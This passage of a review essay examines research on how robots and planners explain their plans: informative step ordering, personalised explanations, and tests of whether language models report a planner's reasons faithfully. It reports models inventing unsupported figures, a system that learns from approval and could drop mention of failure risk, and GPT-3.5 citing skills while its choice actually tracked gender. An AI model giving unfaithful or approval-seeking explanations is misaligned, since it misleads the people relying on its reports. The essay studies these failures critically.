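Suppose a porter meets the hospital robot in a hallway and asks what it is about to do. If the robot lists its steps in order, it begins with calling the lift, which every job requires. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) designed a program that first mentions the steps that best distinguish the robot's plan from the others the listener considers possible.

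The program keeps an estimate of how probable each plan seems to the listener. If π is the robot's actual plan and *o* is something it might say, then, leaving aside uncertainty about the robot's beliefs, the information gained from *o* is

log₂ P(π | *o*) − log₂ P(π),

where P(π) is the plan's probability for the listener beforehand and P(π | *o*) is its probability afterwards. A gain of one bit means that the true plan has become twice as probable.

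Suppose the porter thinks the robot is equally likely to be taking medicine to the ward, medicine to the clinic, linen to the ward or linen to the clinic. Each job has four steps. The robot is actually taking medicine to the ward.

| Step the robot mentions | Jobs that include it | Probability of the true plan afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the lift | 4 | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| Collect medicine | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
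| Go to the ward | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Unlock the ward's medicine cabinet | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |

The robot should therefore mention the cabinet first. When the robot has time to mention several steps, the program compares every combination of that many steps, such as all 45 pairs in a ten-step plan, because two steps that are informative separately may give the listener the same information. The calculation also excludes false statements, because mentioning a step that was not in the plan would reduce the probability of the true plan to zero and make the gain minus infinity.

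Persiani and Hellström tested this order on ten people. In each of 12 scenarios, participants saw a picture of two storerooms joined by a corridor. The robot would collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Sentences describing its plan appeared one at a time, in plan order, in reverse or in the informative order. After each sentence, participants chose the robot's goal from three possibilities or said they did not know.

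With the informative order, participants chose correctly 85% of the time after a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences. They needed half of the plan to do as well with the reverse order, and almost all of it with plan order. They reached the right answer significantly earlier with the informative order than with either alternative. The effect on performance is clear, though the study had few participants and a simple task.

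Reverse order did better than plan order because the last steps of a plan often achieve its goal. In simulations on standard planning problems, reverse order was on average as informative as the computed order for the first tenth of the plan. A designer with no estimate of what the listener believes could therefore get some of the benefit by starting at the end.

The order of the sentences in this experiment also affected content, because after two sentences people in the three conditions had heard different facts. The experiment therefore tested which facts to give first to someone who may not listen to the end. Even the complete lists differed, because plan order tells the listener what happens when and the informative order does not. In one example, the informative order grouped three identical sentences about reaching the warehouse doors at the end. Losing the sequence is a problem for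 someone who has to keep out of the robot's way, though not for someone who only wants to know where it is going.

The participants had to guess a goal, which is different from understanding a choice. The nurse already knows that the robot is bringing medicine to her ward. But she could not learn that the corridor door is locked from any arrangement of the robot's steps, because the locked door is not a step in the plan.

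### When the explanation arrives

A robot can also explain a problem before or after it happens. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared robots that explained a failure after it happened with robots that predicted it and explained it in advance. People rated the early explanations as more understandable and more timely, and trusted the robot more. These results are all ratings. Early explanations could also improve decisions, since a nurse who hears about the locked door before the robot sets off has time to send for the key, but that would need a separate test.

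Gavriilidis and colleagues did measure performance in a separate experiment, in which the same 21 people watched videos of autonomous vessels and answered questions about them. Captions appeared automatically to explain why the vessel was acting as it was, but participants had to select a question to get a "why not" or "what if" explanation. Their answers were correct 76% of the time with the captions, 70% with the "why not" explanations and 60% with the "what if" explanations, compared with 33% for guessing.

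The captions did best overall but worst on questions about where things were, at 47% against about 77% for each of the others. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the captions left people too little time to take in spatial details. But the explanations differed in content as well as delivery, so the gap could equally come from the content. Comparing the same explanations given as captions and given on request would show which caused it.

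### Brief and detailed replies

Designers often treat the length of a message as presentation and the reason it gives as content. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, varied the two independently. Their robot arm sorts cubes onto shelves and asks for help when it meets a cube that it does not recognise or cannot reach. Its messages are brief or detailed, with or without a reason.

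| | No reason | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | An error has occurred. | The item is incorrect; swap the cube. |
| Detailed | The robot cannot put the item on the shelf. | The robot cannot reach the item because it is outside the camera's view; move it into the square. |

Kumar and Edan compared two sequences of messages that varied in length and in whether they gave a reason. Both sequences began with a brief message without a reason. If the user asked what was wrong, both gave a detailed message without a reason. They differed only when the user asked why, when one gave a brief reason and the other a detailed one. Testing every combination of length and justification separately would have made it possible to measure the effect of each factor.

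Five of the ten participants solved the problem with the brief reason, and eight of ten with the detailed one. A difference of three people could easily be chance, and Kumar and Edan present the study as a test of feasibility. The study also cannot show whether giving a reason helps, because participants were given one on both paths. In the sample conversations, the brief reason goes with the unrecognised cube and the detailed reason with the cube out of reach. If Kumar and Edan used this pairing throughout, the results may differ because one problem was easier to fix.

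The extra length also added information. "Swap the cube" tells the user what to do but not which cube would be acceptable, while "move it into the square" specifies exactly where the cube has to go. If the detailed reply did help, that information is the most likely reason.

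## Tests of explanations fitted to the individual

In most of the experiments described so far, everyone in a group received the same kind of explanation. To fit explanations to individuals, a system must first learn something about each person. Preferences are easier to learn than gaps in knowledge, because the system can ask people what they like or keep track of what they accept. It has to infer what they know, because the nurse can say whether she likes maps but not which facts she is missing.

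### Fitting to what the person knows

#### Working out who is asking

Model reconciliation, which corrects a person's beliefs until the plan makes sense to her, requires a record of those beliefs. In *Not all users are the same*, Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) relax this requirement by assuming that people fall into a few types whose members share the same beliefs. Their system is not told which type a person belongs to and infers it from her reactions.

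The program treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a way of making a series of choices when part of the situation, here the person's type, is hidden. It keeps a probability for each type, revises the probabilities after every reaction, and chooses messages that keep the expected penalty low. Each message adds to the penalty, and so does each step of the plan that the person still finds unexpected.

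Suppose four out of five people who ask about the lift are like the nurse, who thinks the corridor is open. The fifth is like the porter, who knows about the locked door but not the flood. The robot loses one point for each message it sends, and another point whenever the person still finds the lift odd.

| What the robot mentions first | Cost with a nurse | Cost with a porter | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
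| Both facts | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| The locked door | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| The flooded passage | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |

The robot should start with the door and mention the flood only if the person is still puzzled. Reactions are not perfectly reliable, so the program treats them as evidence. If 5% of nurses and 95% of porters would still be puzzled after hearing about the door, a puzzled reaction raises the probability that the person is a porter from 20% to 83%.

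The program could also deliberately stay silent to see who was puzzled. In simulations, a simple method that ignored the value of learning someone's type generally did about as well as one that looked two steps ahead. Soni and colleagues had expected this, because a message meant for the wrong type produces an unexpected reaction, which lets the program correct its mistake.

The program collects observers' judgements about which steps they would expect after reading certain messages. It then groups observers who need similar messages, so nobody has to define the types in advance. With simulated observers, it found the right groups in every setting except one, where observers of two types had found nothing odd in the examples.

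Soni and colleagues tested the explanations on 40 people, who supervised a robot taking a disaster victim to a shelter. There were five types of supervisor, each wrong about two things. One type, for example, believed that refuelling was unnecessary and that puddles could break the robot. Each participant learned one type's version of the task, then marked the robot's steps as expected or unexpected while receiving explanations. Half received personalised explanations, and the rest received explanations chosen to make the plan understandable to all five types.

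| Average result | Messages for all types | Personalised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.60 | 3.45 |

All three differences are significant. The quiz is the most informative measure because its two true statements were the facts the participant's type needed. Messages meant for all types presumably also included those facts, so the lower scores suggest that the additional facts made them harder to remember. This result supports Grice's maxim of quantity using a memory test rather than a rating.

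The experiment's conditions favoured the program. Participants learned their beliefs from the same descriptions that defined the types, so everyone fitted a type exactly, whereas real hospital staff might hold any mixture of beliefs about the door and the passage. Participants also reacted to every step, which a busy nurse would not do. The experiment shows that personalised content can help when the types are right, but not how often a program would find the right types among real users.

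#### Avoiding words the person doesn't know

A program that knows little about someone can assume she knows almost nothing, which makes its explanations too long, or it can guess what she knows and risk leaving out something she needs. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) adds another source of information, a list of terms she recognises. But she may recognise a term without knowing how it relates to the task.

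Their program shortens explanations by "forgetting" terms that are not on the list. If KB is a set of logical statements and λ is the term to forget, the result is

F(KB, λ) = KB↓λ ∪ Res(KB↑λ, λ).

KB↓λ contains the statements that do not mention λ, and KB↑λ contains those that do. Res combines pairs of statements in KB↑λ in a way that eliminates λ. For example, suppose the robot wants to explain why the corridor is blocked, and its explanation has four statements:

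1. A fire drill is under way.
2. The robot has no key card.
3. A fire drill engages lock M3.
4. If lock M3 is engaged and the robot has no key card, the corridor is blocked.

The nurse has never heard of lock M3. Forgetting M3 merges the last two statements into "if a fire drill is under way and the robot has no key card, the corridor is blocked". The explanation now has three statements and no unfamiliar terms. Everything in it follows from the original statements, so it is still faithful to the planner. But a technician who could release M3 by hand would need the longer version.

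Forgetting every unfamiliar term can reduce an explanation to "the corridor is blocked because it is blocked". The program therefore forgets only enough to bring the number of statements down to a chosen limit. An explanation that meets the limit may still contain words the person doesn't know, since a short one can meet it with M3 still included. It may also still be too long to read easily. In one delivery problem, the limit was four-fifths of the original length, and the program met it by forgetting 17 terms, which cut the explanation from 85 statements to 68.

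Vasileiou and Yeoh surveyed 120 people about a robot that had moved across a grid and, without being asked, sent some data to its supervisor. The explanations were in English, but random Greek letters replaced some of the terms. Three groups of participants learned the meanings of one, two or three letters respectively. In each group, half read an explanation that used only the terms they knew, and the other half read the original explanation.

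People who had learned two letters rated how well each explanation helped them understand the robot's decision, giving the personalised one 4.45 out of 5 and the original 2.60, on a scale starting at 1. The personalised explanation did significantly better on all seven questions among people who had learned one or two letters, but on only three of the questions among those who had learned three letters.

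The survey did not test whether anyone understood the robot. People unsurprisingly dislike unexplained Greek letters, but the survey did not include the option of defining them. Moore and Paris's system for programmers defined an unfamiliar term instead of removing it. A definition makes the message longer, but the person learns a word she may need again.

### Fitting to what the person prefers

#### Letting people choose the settings

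The simplest way to fit an explanation to someone's preferences is to ask for them. Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, let people choose four settings:

- the objective, such as the shortest or the safest route;
- the locality, meaning which part of the route to describe;
- the specificity, meaning every step or only important places;
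- the corpus, or vocabulary, such as "moves east in grid 12" or "moves along the corridor".

The program selects the parts of the route that match these settings and fills in a sentence template for each. For one set of preferences, it produces five sentences that give every move from a landmark to the destination. For another, it describes a whole route in three sentences.

Changing the objective setting makes the robot plan a new route, so it changes what the robot does as well as what it explains. Boggess and colleagues call changes to the other three settings "cosmetic", but describing fewer turns also changes the explanation's content.

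None of the settings determines which reasons the person receives. If she asks why the robot moves east, the answer is that moving east is part of the optimal plan for the shortest route and that another action cannot guarantee that route. This answer is close to "because it got me closer to the goal", which Fox and colleagues rejected.

In an online study, 88 people compared personalised explanations with basic ones on a series of maps. They were significantly more satisfied with the personalised explanations, but their ratings of their own understanding did not differ. The study did not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the explanations also differed in content. In the published examples, the personalised explanation includes a reason ("because it leads to the shortest route"), while the basic one mentions only that the robot is heading for the destination.

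People chose the personalised explanation 57% of the time when they compared explanations map by map, but 92% said at the end that they preferred it overall. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked being able to choose. A fairer test would give some participants explanations that used another person's settings. If those participants were as satisfied as the ones who got their own settings, the fit between settings and person would not explain the satisfaction.

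People's choices varied less than the case for personalisation might suggest. Of the 88 people, 77 chose left-and-right directions over landmarks, and 69 wanted all the information. A fixed default would have given most people what they chose on both settings.

A default can also come from studying what people in general prefer. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) asked how much importance people attach to different kinds of correction that the theory treats as equivalent. Their results suggest that people prefer corrections about the effects of actions, as mentioned earlier. A program could follow this preference without keeping profiles, but only a separate test could show whether the preferred corrections are easier to understand or remember.

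#### Planning the explanation as part of the task

The timing of a robot's explanation can matter as much as its content. Halilovic, Krivic and Canal (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation*, make explaining an action in the robot's planning problem, alongside moving and fetching. The planner can then choose when to explain. It also chooses between text and pictures, much or little detail, a short or long message, and an account of part or all of the route.

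The robot does not know what the person wants, so the model gives each preference a probability. In one example, a library visitor wants text with probability 0.6 and pictures with probability 0.4. The visitor also wants little detail with probability 0.7 and a long explanation with probability 0.8. A robot librarian that arrives late with a book gives this visitor a long visual explanation with little detail.

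In this plan, the robot uses pictures although text is more probable, because the program draws preferences at random to reflect its uncertainty. The program also draws each preference separately, so it can choose a long explanation with little detail, which few people would want. Halilovic and colleagues did not test the method on users, and they note that its accuracy depends on good initial probabilities.

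#### Learning from what people accept

COMPASS, the system that Gricel Vázquez and colleagues describe in *Mind the Prompt*, is designed to learn preferences from experience. It chooses among two levels of detail, two tones and three formats for an explanation, which gives 12 possible combinations. It then inserts its choices into the instructions for a language model, which writes the text.

COMPASS also uses a POMDP, but the hidden state is the person's current attention and understanding, not her beliefs about the task. It combines three kinds of information: a profile (AI expert, domain expert such as a finance manager, or non-expert), a record of which explanations people with that profile have accepted, and a prediction of the person's mental state. The prediction might come from eye-tracking or records of how she uses the system. Vázquez and colleagues did not build this predictor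 and assume that one is available.

For each option, the program first estimates the probability that someone with this profile will accept it. If people have accepted the option A times and rejected it R times, the estimate is

r = (A + 1) / (A + R + 2).

It then gives the option a value:

value = 5 + κ × 15 × r^0.88.

The exponent makes improvements to unpopular options count slightly more than equal improvements to popular ones. The factor κ is 1 if the option suits the person's mental state, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it does not.

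In one scenario, an AI expert asks COMPASS to explain a plan for robots and a worker on a building site. COMPASS answers in paragraphs, a format AI experts have accepted 29 times and rejected 8 times. By the time she asks again, they have accepted it 34 times and rejected it 57 times. The table shows how this changes the value, with κ set to 1. The scenario gives no figures for the step-by-step list, so those in its row are invented.

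| Format | Accepted | Rejected | r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph, first request | 29 | 8 | 0.77 | 16.9 |
| Paragraph, second request | 34 | 57 | 0.38 | 11.3 |
| Step-by-step list | 12 | 8 | 0.59 | 14.4 |

COMPASS chooses the format with the highest value, which is a paragraph for the user's first request and a list for her second. The format changes because other AI experts rejected paragraphs, though nothing in the scenario suggests that she disliked hers. The system is therefore fitting the explanation more to her profile than to her as an individual.

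Later the same expert returns after a long day, and the predictor rates her attention as probably low. COMPASS switches to a short answer in bullet points. To see why, suppose long and short answers have the same acceptance record, but long ones suit only alert people and short ones suit only tired people. COMPASS weights each answer's value by the probability of each mental state, so it chooses the short answer once she is more likely tired than alert. The penalties of 0.75 and 0.5 affect how readily it switches when the acceptance records differ. Vázquez and colleagues chose these penalties rather than measuring them.

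#### What the COMPASS survey measured

Vázquez and colleagues surveyed 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and 4 domain experts about two plans, one for the building site and one for a farm. Participants first read an explanation with settings chosen for their profile. They described its detail, tone and format, and rated how appropriate each was. They then chose their own settings and rated a second explanation written to match.

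Readers did not always think the language model's explanations matched the settings. Of the 19 people who read a "detailed" explanation of the building plan, 12 thought it was a summary. For the farm plan, 13 of the 19 recognised the explanation as detailed. People had nothing to compare the first text with, so "detailed" may have meant different things to them. This is a problem for any system that learns from such settings, because someone who rejects a "detailed" explanation may want more detail.

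Each participant rated each explanation separately for detail, tone and format. The table shows how many ratings rose, fell or stayed the same after the change.

| Group | Building plan: rose / fell / same | Farm plan: rose / fell / same |
|---|---|---|
| 15 AI experts | 21 / 10 / 14 | 24 / 11 / 10 |
| 13 non-experts | 16 / 13 / 10 | 17 / 7 / 15 |
| 4 domain experts | 3 / 7 / 2 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Ratings tended to rise for AI experts and non-experts and fall for domain experts, even though the domain experts had chosen the new settings themselves. There were only four domain experts, so this could easily be chance. Some of their ratings also could not rise, because all four had given the first building explanation full marks for tone and the first farm explanation full marks for format. Six of the 12 ratings that fell were for these two items.

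Almost all the domain experts still gave the second explanation 4 out of 5 for helping them understand the plan better. Most people in the other groups also reported a moderate or large improvement. But everyone had already read one explanation of the same plan, and a second would probably help even if its style had not changed. A comparison group that received a second explanation with the original settings would show how much of the improvement came from adapting the explanation.

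The survey also did not test the part of COMPASS that learns. Participants stated their preferences directly, so the second explanation did not depend on a record of acceptance or a prediction of attention. Vázquez and colleagues demonstrated these only in the scenario with the AI expert.

### Whether explanations should follow preferences

The household robot survey found that people with different experience want to know different things. This is one argument for adapting explanations to the individual, and it supports changing their content at least as much as their tone or format. None of the studies of COMPASS or the other preference-based systems tested whether novices and experts make better decisions when each group receives explanations designed for it.

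A second argument, made by Vázquez and colleagues, is that stating preferences takes effort and people do it inconsistently, so a system should infer what it can and make feedback optional. In Boggess and colleagues' study, 35 of the 88 people never changed their settings, perhaps because they were content with their first choice or did not want to bother with another. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) proposes giving a language model a memory of each user so that it can adjust the level of detail, but leaves the user study to future work. Inferring preferences could plausibly save users effort, but this is untested, and the saving would have to outweigh the effort of dealing with wrong guesses.

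#### When people like explanations that help them less

Following people's preferences might give them explanations they like but do not use well. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture with highlighted regions. A planner found the shortest route, but the car suggested the wrong direction about 30% of the time. In those cases, the explanation mentioned an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, which participants had learned to treat as a warning.

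In the first study, 30 people used all three forms. They liked sentences best, and they followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures. Decision trees took longer to read but led to fewer consecutive mistakes. Silva and colleagues also grouped people by their favourite form and found no sign that people performed best with it.

The second study compared ways of choosing the form for each of 60 people. One version used only their yes-or-no answers about whether they wanted to see a form again. A "balanced" version also used their record of mistakes. It chose each form with probability

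d_B = λ × d_P + (1 − λ) × d_T,

where d_P is the probability based on preference and d_T the probability based on performance. The weight λ is high when the program expects the person to take the right turn and low when it expects a mistake. Suppose that preference gives sentences a probability of 0.2 and performance gives them 0.7. If the program is 80% confident that the person is about to go wrong, λ is 0.2 and the probability of a sentence is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6.

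The version that followed preferences alone received significantly more positive answers during the task. People using it also accepted wrong advice significantly more often and took longer routes than they did with the balanced version. Afterwards, they did not seem to think it had fitted their preferences better. Silva and colleagues conclude that people cared more about completing the task than about getting their favourite form of explanation.

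The balanced version did not do significantly better than giving everyone sentences. This gives a designer who already knows which form works best for most people a reason not to personalise the form. The balanced version could still be useful where nobody knows the best form, but it needs data on the right turn to predict mistakes, and a system with that data could suggest the right turn instead.

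Silva and colleagues found that people's approval of a form of explanation can be a poor guide to whether it will help them notice bad advice. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and planted the errors, so the study does not show how people respond to a planner's real reasons.

#### When acceptance is the reward

COMPASS has a related weakness, because its formula rewards acceptance and has no term for truth or understanding. COMPASS chooses only detail, tone and format, so it cannot directly select a false reason. But if managers on the building site usually accept short summaries and reject longer accounts that mention a robot's chance of failure, COMPASS will learn to give them the summaries.

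Nobody has yet tested whether this happens over repeated use. Silva and colleagues' preference-only version is the closest evidence, because it also learned from approval and its users followed more bad advice. A direct test would let COMPASS learn from many users, then measure what the later explanations leave out and whether readers can still spot a faulty plan. A designer could also change the reward, for example by counting correct answers to a question about the plan instead of acceptances. Answering a question takes more effort than saying yes or no, however, so the burden of giving feedback would return.

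#### When a profile misleads

A profile is useful only if it helps the system choose between explanations. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, surveyed 468 people about a household robot's actions. Each explanation gave the robot's goal, the belief that prompted the action, both, or only a restatement of the action. For example, the robot prepared a meal because it believed it was close to a usual mealtime. Explanations with both a goal and a belief were the most useful overall.

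People with a more positive attitude towards the robot rated every type of explanation as more useful. Recording this attitude in a profile would therefore help a designer predict ratings, but would not help the robot choose which type to give. Other traits may be more informative, since Kopecka and colleagues found that ratings of some types, but not others, varied with how people think about causes, such as whether they attribute events to a person's character or to the situation. These were all ratings of usefulness, so the survey does not show that choosing explanations by such a trait would improve anyone's understanding.

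Profiles can also fail to change the text as intended. In a second COMPASS survey, five people with a computer science background read 72 explanations and guessed the intended audience of each. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building plan and 62.4% for the farm plan, while random guessing among the three profiles would give about 33%. For the farm plan, they recognised 90% of the explanations meant for AI experts but only 23.3% of those meant for non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that terms such as "Pareto optimality" made the texts seem technical even when the tone was casual. Because the judges all had a computer science background, the survey does not show whether non-experts could follow the texts.

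A correct profile can still be too broad. COMPASS would treat both the nurse and the porter as non-experts. Soni and colleagues' program could tell them apart after one reaction to the news about the door, if it had already learned that some staff know about it and others do not.

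## Tests of whether language models report the planner's reasons correctly

A template prints a wrong reason only if its author wrote the pattern badly or the program supplied a wrong fact. A language model can give a wrong reason even without such errors. It can tell the nurse why the robot took the lift in a short or long message, in a formal or friendly tone, and it can mention the locked door, the flooded passage or cleaners who were never there. All of these messages could read equally well, so good presentation is no evidence of correct content. How to check the content depends on whether the model is wording reasons that a planner computed, working out what the recipient believes, or explaining a plan of its own.

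### Wording reasons that a planner computed

In the dialogue system built by Fouilhé and colleagues, a program computes the goal conflicts and corrections, and several copies of the language model GPT-4.1-mini translate between this program and the user. Errors can enter at each step. If a parent types "Do I have the time to buy shoes?", one copy has to recognise that the parent is asking whether a goal is possible, and that buying shoes matches the goal of shopping. Another translates new goals into logic, turning "never bring kids shopping" into a formula stating that the children are never at the shop. A third selects from the computed answers, summarises them and writes the reply.

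Fouilhé and colleagues checked the first step by hand on 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the language model had identified both the type of question and the goals correctly in 91. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. In most of the failures, the model either asked for clarification unnecessarily or treated the question as a follow-up that needed no new computation. The second error is riskier than the first, which only wastes time, because the model then writes a reply without the computed answer it needs.

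The other two steps remain unchecked. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the translation of new goals during their experiment so that everyone worked on the same task, and they treated measuring the correctness of summaries as beyond the scope of their paper.

Summaries are easy to get wrong. Suppose again that cooking conflicts with the match and shopping conflicts with visiting the grandmother, so there are four possible corrections. "Give up cooking or the match, and also shopping or the visit" correctly summarises all four. "Give up cooking or the match" is shorter and just as fluent, but a parent who follows it will still have no plan. Ratings might not reveal such errors, since participants rated the dialogue more helpful than templates even though they scored about the same with both.

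Other systems leave more to the language model. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* prompts the model to shorten the original text and simplify its language while keeping the same meaning. These aims can conflict, and only comparing the two texts can show whether the meaning has changed.

COMPASS, the system in *Mind the Prompt*, treats the planner as a black box, so it gives the language model the planning problem and the finished plan but no computed reasons. In its building-site example, either of two robots can prepare the foundations at a cost of 2, one with a 99% success rate and the other with 98%. A language model could easily write that the planner chose the first robot for its reliability, when the deciding factor was the cost of moving the robots around the site, at 10 units a move. COMPASS also uses a language model to translate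 a plain English description into the planner's input. If that translation is wrong and no expert notices, the explanation may be faithful to a plan for the wrong problem.

#### A measurement on a lunar rover planner

In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model's answers matched a planner's results. Their planner controls a simulated rover that has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach its destination. The language model can rerun the planner under new conditions and look up mission documents, the planner's code and saved results. If a scientist asks why the rover does not visit the sites in another order, the model can have the planner try that order. In one such run, the alternative order took 24.45 hours, which is over the limit,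 while the original plan took 20.15.

Ho and colleagues asked four versions of this assistant 115 questions, four times each. A second language model judged what share of the factual claims in the answers were supported by the planner's data. The last column of the table shows how often the assistant was right to answer, ask for clarification or decline.

| What GPT-5.4 had to work with | Claims with support | Right kind of response |
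|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 26.7% | 78.0% |
| Instructions as well | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| Instructions and planning tools | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| Instructions, tools and documents | 90.9% | 79.1% |

The instructions required the assistant to base every claim on the question or on a tool's result. Used alone, they doubled the share of supported claims, but the assistant responded in the right way much less often. Most of the questions called for an answer, so it probably declined questions it should have answered. Measuring only the share of supported claims may therefore reward an assistant for explaining less.

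These percentages depend on the judge's accuracy. Ho and colleagues labelled 50 answers by hand and found that the labels from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged GPT-5.4's answers, matched theirs 87.8% of the time. When they swapped the two models, only 65.3% of Claude's claims had support, but GPT-5.4's labels as judge matched the human ones only half the time, no better than chance. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that Claude makes more unsupported claims. Reading the answers did reveal some invented details, however. Asked how much time the plan left to spare, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude added that one stage of the trip accounted for 1.4 hours of this, a figure that none of the tools had produced.

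A claim may also be supported without being the planner's reason, and the assistant was least consistent on questions that asked for reasons. Its answers stayed accurate when Ho and colleagues reworded questions about single facts or requests to rerun the planner. But when they asked in different ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice at a site against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula, a weighted sum, and sometimes wrongly claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. The assistant made unsupported claims when asked about things the planner's code does but the retrieved documents do not describe, such as zigzagging when the rover has to drive towards the sun. Documenting these parts of the planner would be an obvious remedy.

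The assistant used all the expected tools with the expected inputs for only 46.8% of the questions. This figure overstates the errors, because some of its other choices also led to correct answers. But if the assistant has the planner test the wrong alternative, its answer may not address the scientist's question, even if every claim in it is supported. Ho and colleagues tested the answers, but not whether scientists understood them or made better plans with them.

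#### Checking the wording

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model can distort a correct explanation by overinterpreting it, or by omitting or inventing causes. They recommend constraining the prompt, requiring a fixed output structure and adding a verification step.

With a planner, a program could turn each sentence of the message back into a formal statement and check it against the planner's model. This would catch the mention of the cleaners, who are not in the model. To catch omissions, the program would also have to check that the message includes every necessary fact from the computed explanation.

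### Working out what the recipient believes

A language model might be able to supply the beliefs that model reconciliation needs by inferring them from what the person says.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which either the person or the robot may lack information. The robot stores its knowledge as a list of facts and predicts what the person will do. If the person interrupts, or does something unexpected and explains why, a language model infers which of them is missing a fact and what that fact is. The robot then either updates its list or tells the person the missing fact in a template sentence, in which case the person repeats what they were told.

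The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

d(π^H(R), π^R) + d(π^R(H), π^H).

Here π^R is how the robot will act, and π^H(R) is how the human expects it to act. π^H is how the human will act, and π^R(H) is how the robot expects the human to act. The function d measures how much two ways of acting differ. If the nurse says that the corridor would be quicker, the language model should infer that she doesn't know the door is locked. If the porter says he has just unlocked it, the model should infer that the robot's information is out of date. The template controls the wording, but the language model selects the fact. A well-worded explanation may therefore correct a belief that the person never held.

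Moorman and colleagues describe a user study but report no results. In it, a person and a robot host a dinner party, each starting with correct but incomplete information. After each exchange, the researchers would count how many facts only one of the two knows. This would test whether the system can fill gaps in knowledge, but not whether it can tell who is right when the person and the robot contradict each other.

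The robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* is an arm mounted on a wheelchair. When its user asks why it cannot grasp the "greenish cup", a language model looks for a matching object and action in the robot's records. The search can end in five ways:

- the robot does not know this kind of object;
- it knows the object but does not see one;
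- it has not learned the action;
- something must happen before it can perform the action;
- it can perform the action after all.

The user can then contradict the explanation. If the robot replies that a drawer is already open and the user answers that it is closed, the system changes the robot's record. This would help a nurse who knows that the corridor door is now open, but if she is mistaken, the system will add her mistake to the record.

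The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded or photographed situations, running each one three times. It was correct every time when the explanation was that the robot could not see an object, and 78.8% of the time when the explanation was an unmet condition. Of its suggestions for solving a problem, 78.1% were correct. Many errors came from labels. For example, the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4%. A model that saw only the camera image and general background did considerably worse on every test, which suggests that the robot's own records were necessary.

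One author and a language model labelled the answers, and the reported accuracies average the two sets of labels. The same model had written the answers, although its labels agreed closely with the author's. There was no user study, so the results do not show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

The tests also cover an easier problem than the nurse's. Someone who asks why the robot cannot grasp a cup shows that she thinks there is a cup, whereas the question "Why did you take the lift?" does not show what the nurse believes about the corridor. The researchers leave explanations of why one plan is better than another to future work.

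### Explaining plans that the language model made

The view that language models cannot plan reliably by themselves is out of date, though several papers on explainable planning rest on it, including the one by Fouilhé and colleagues. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks, some of which needed more than a thousand steps, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. GPT-3.5 had solved none of the tasks, even with the names intact. Newer models have since come out. However, any valid plan counted as a success, and conventional planners keep a clear advantage when the plan has to be optimal.

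*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports a weaker result. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write out the whole plan first, but only 40% when it acted step by step and any impossible action ended the attempt. The models recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. They included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is old and small, so these figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The failure on impossible tasks still matters for explanation, because a system that does not recognise that a goal is impossible cannot correctly explain why it is.

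Both experiments checked the plans but not the models' explanations of them. A language model could return the lift plan and explain that the corridor door is locked. A validation program can confirm both the plan and the fact about the door, but the model may have chosen the lift because hospital robots in its training data usually take lifts. Records of a model's actions can sometimes expose a false explanation. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' step-by-step tests, the systems changed the situation far more often than they inspected it. If such a system attributed a move to something it had just checked, the record would show whether the check took place. More general tests of faithfulness examine how a model's choices change with its input.

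#### Changing one part of the input

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares what affects a language model's answers with what its explanations mention. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the other candidate's age and skills. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

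The method starts with a question *x* that contains several concepts, such as the candidates' ages and genders. A second language model rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept *C* is

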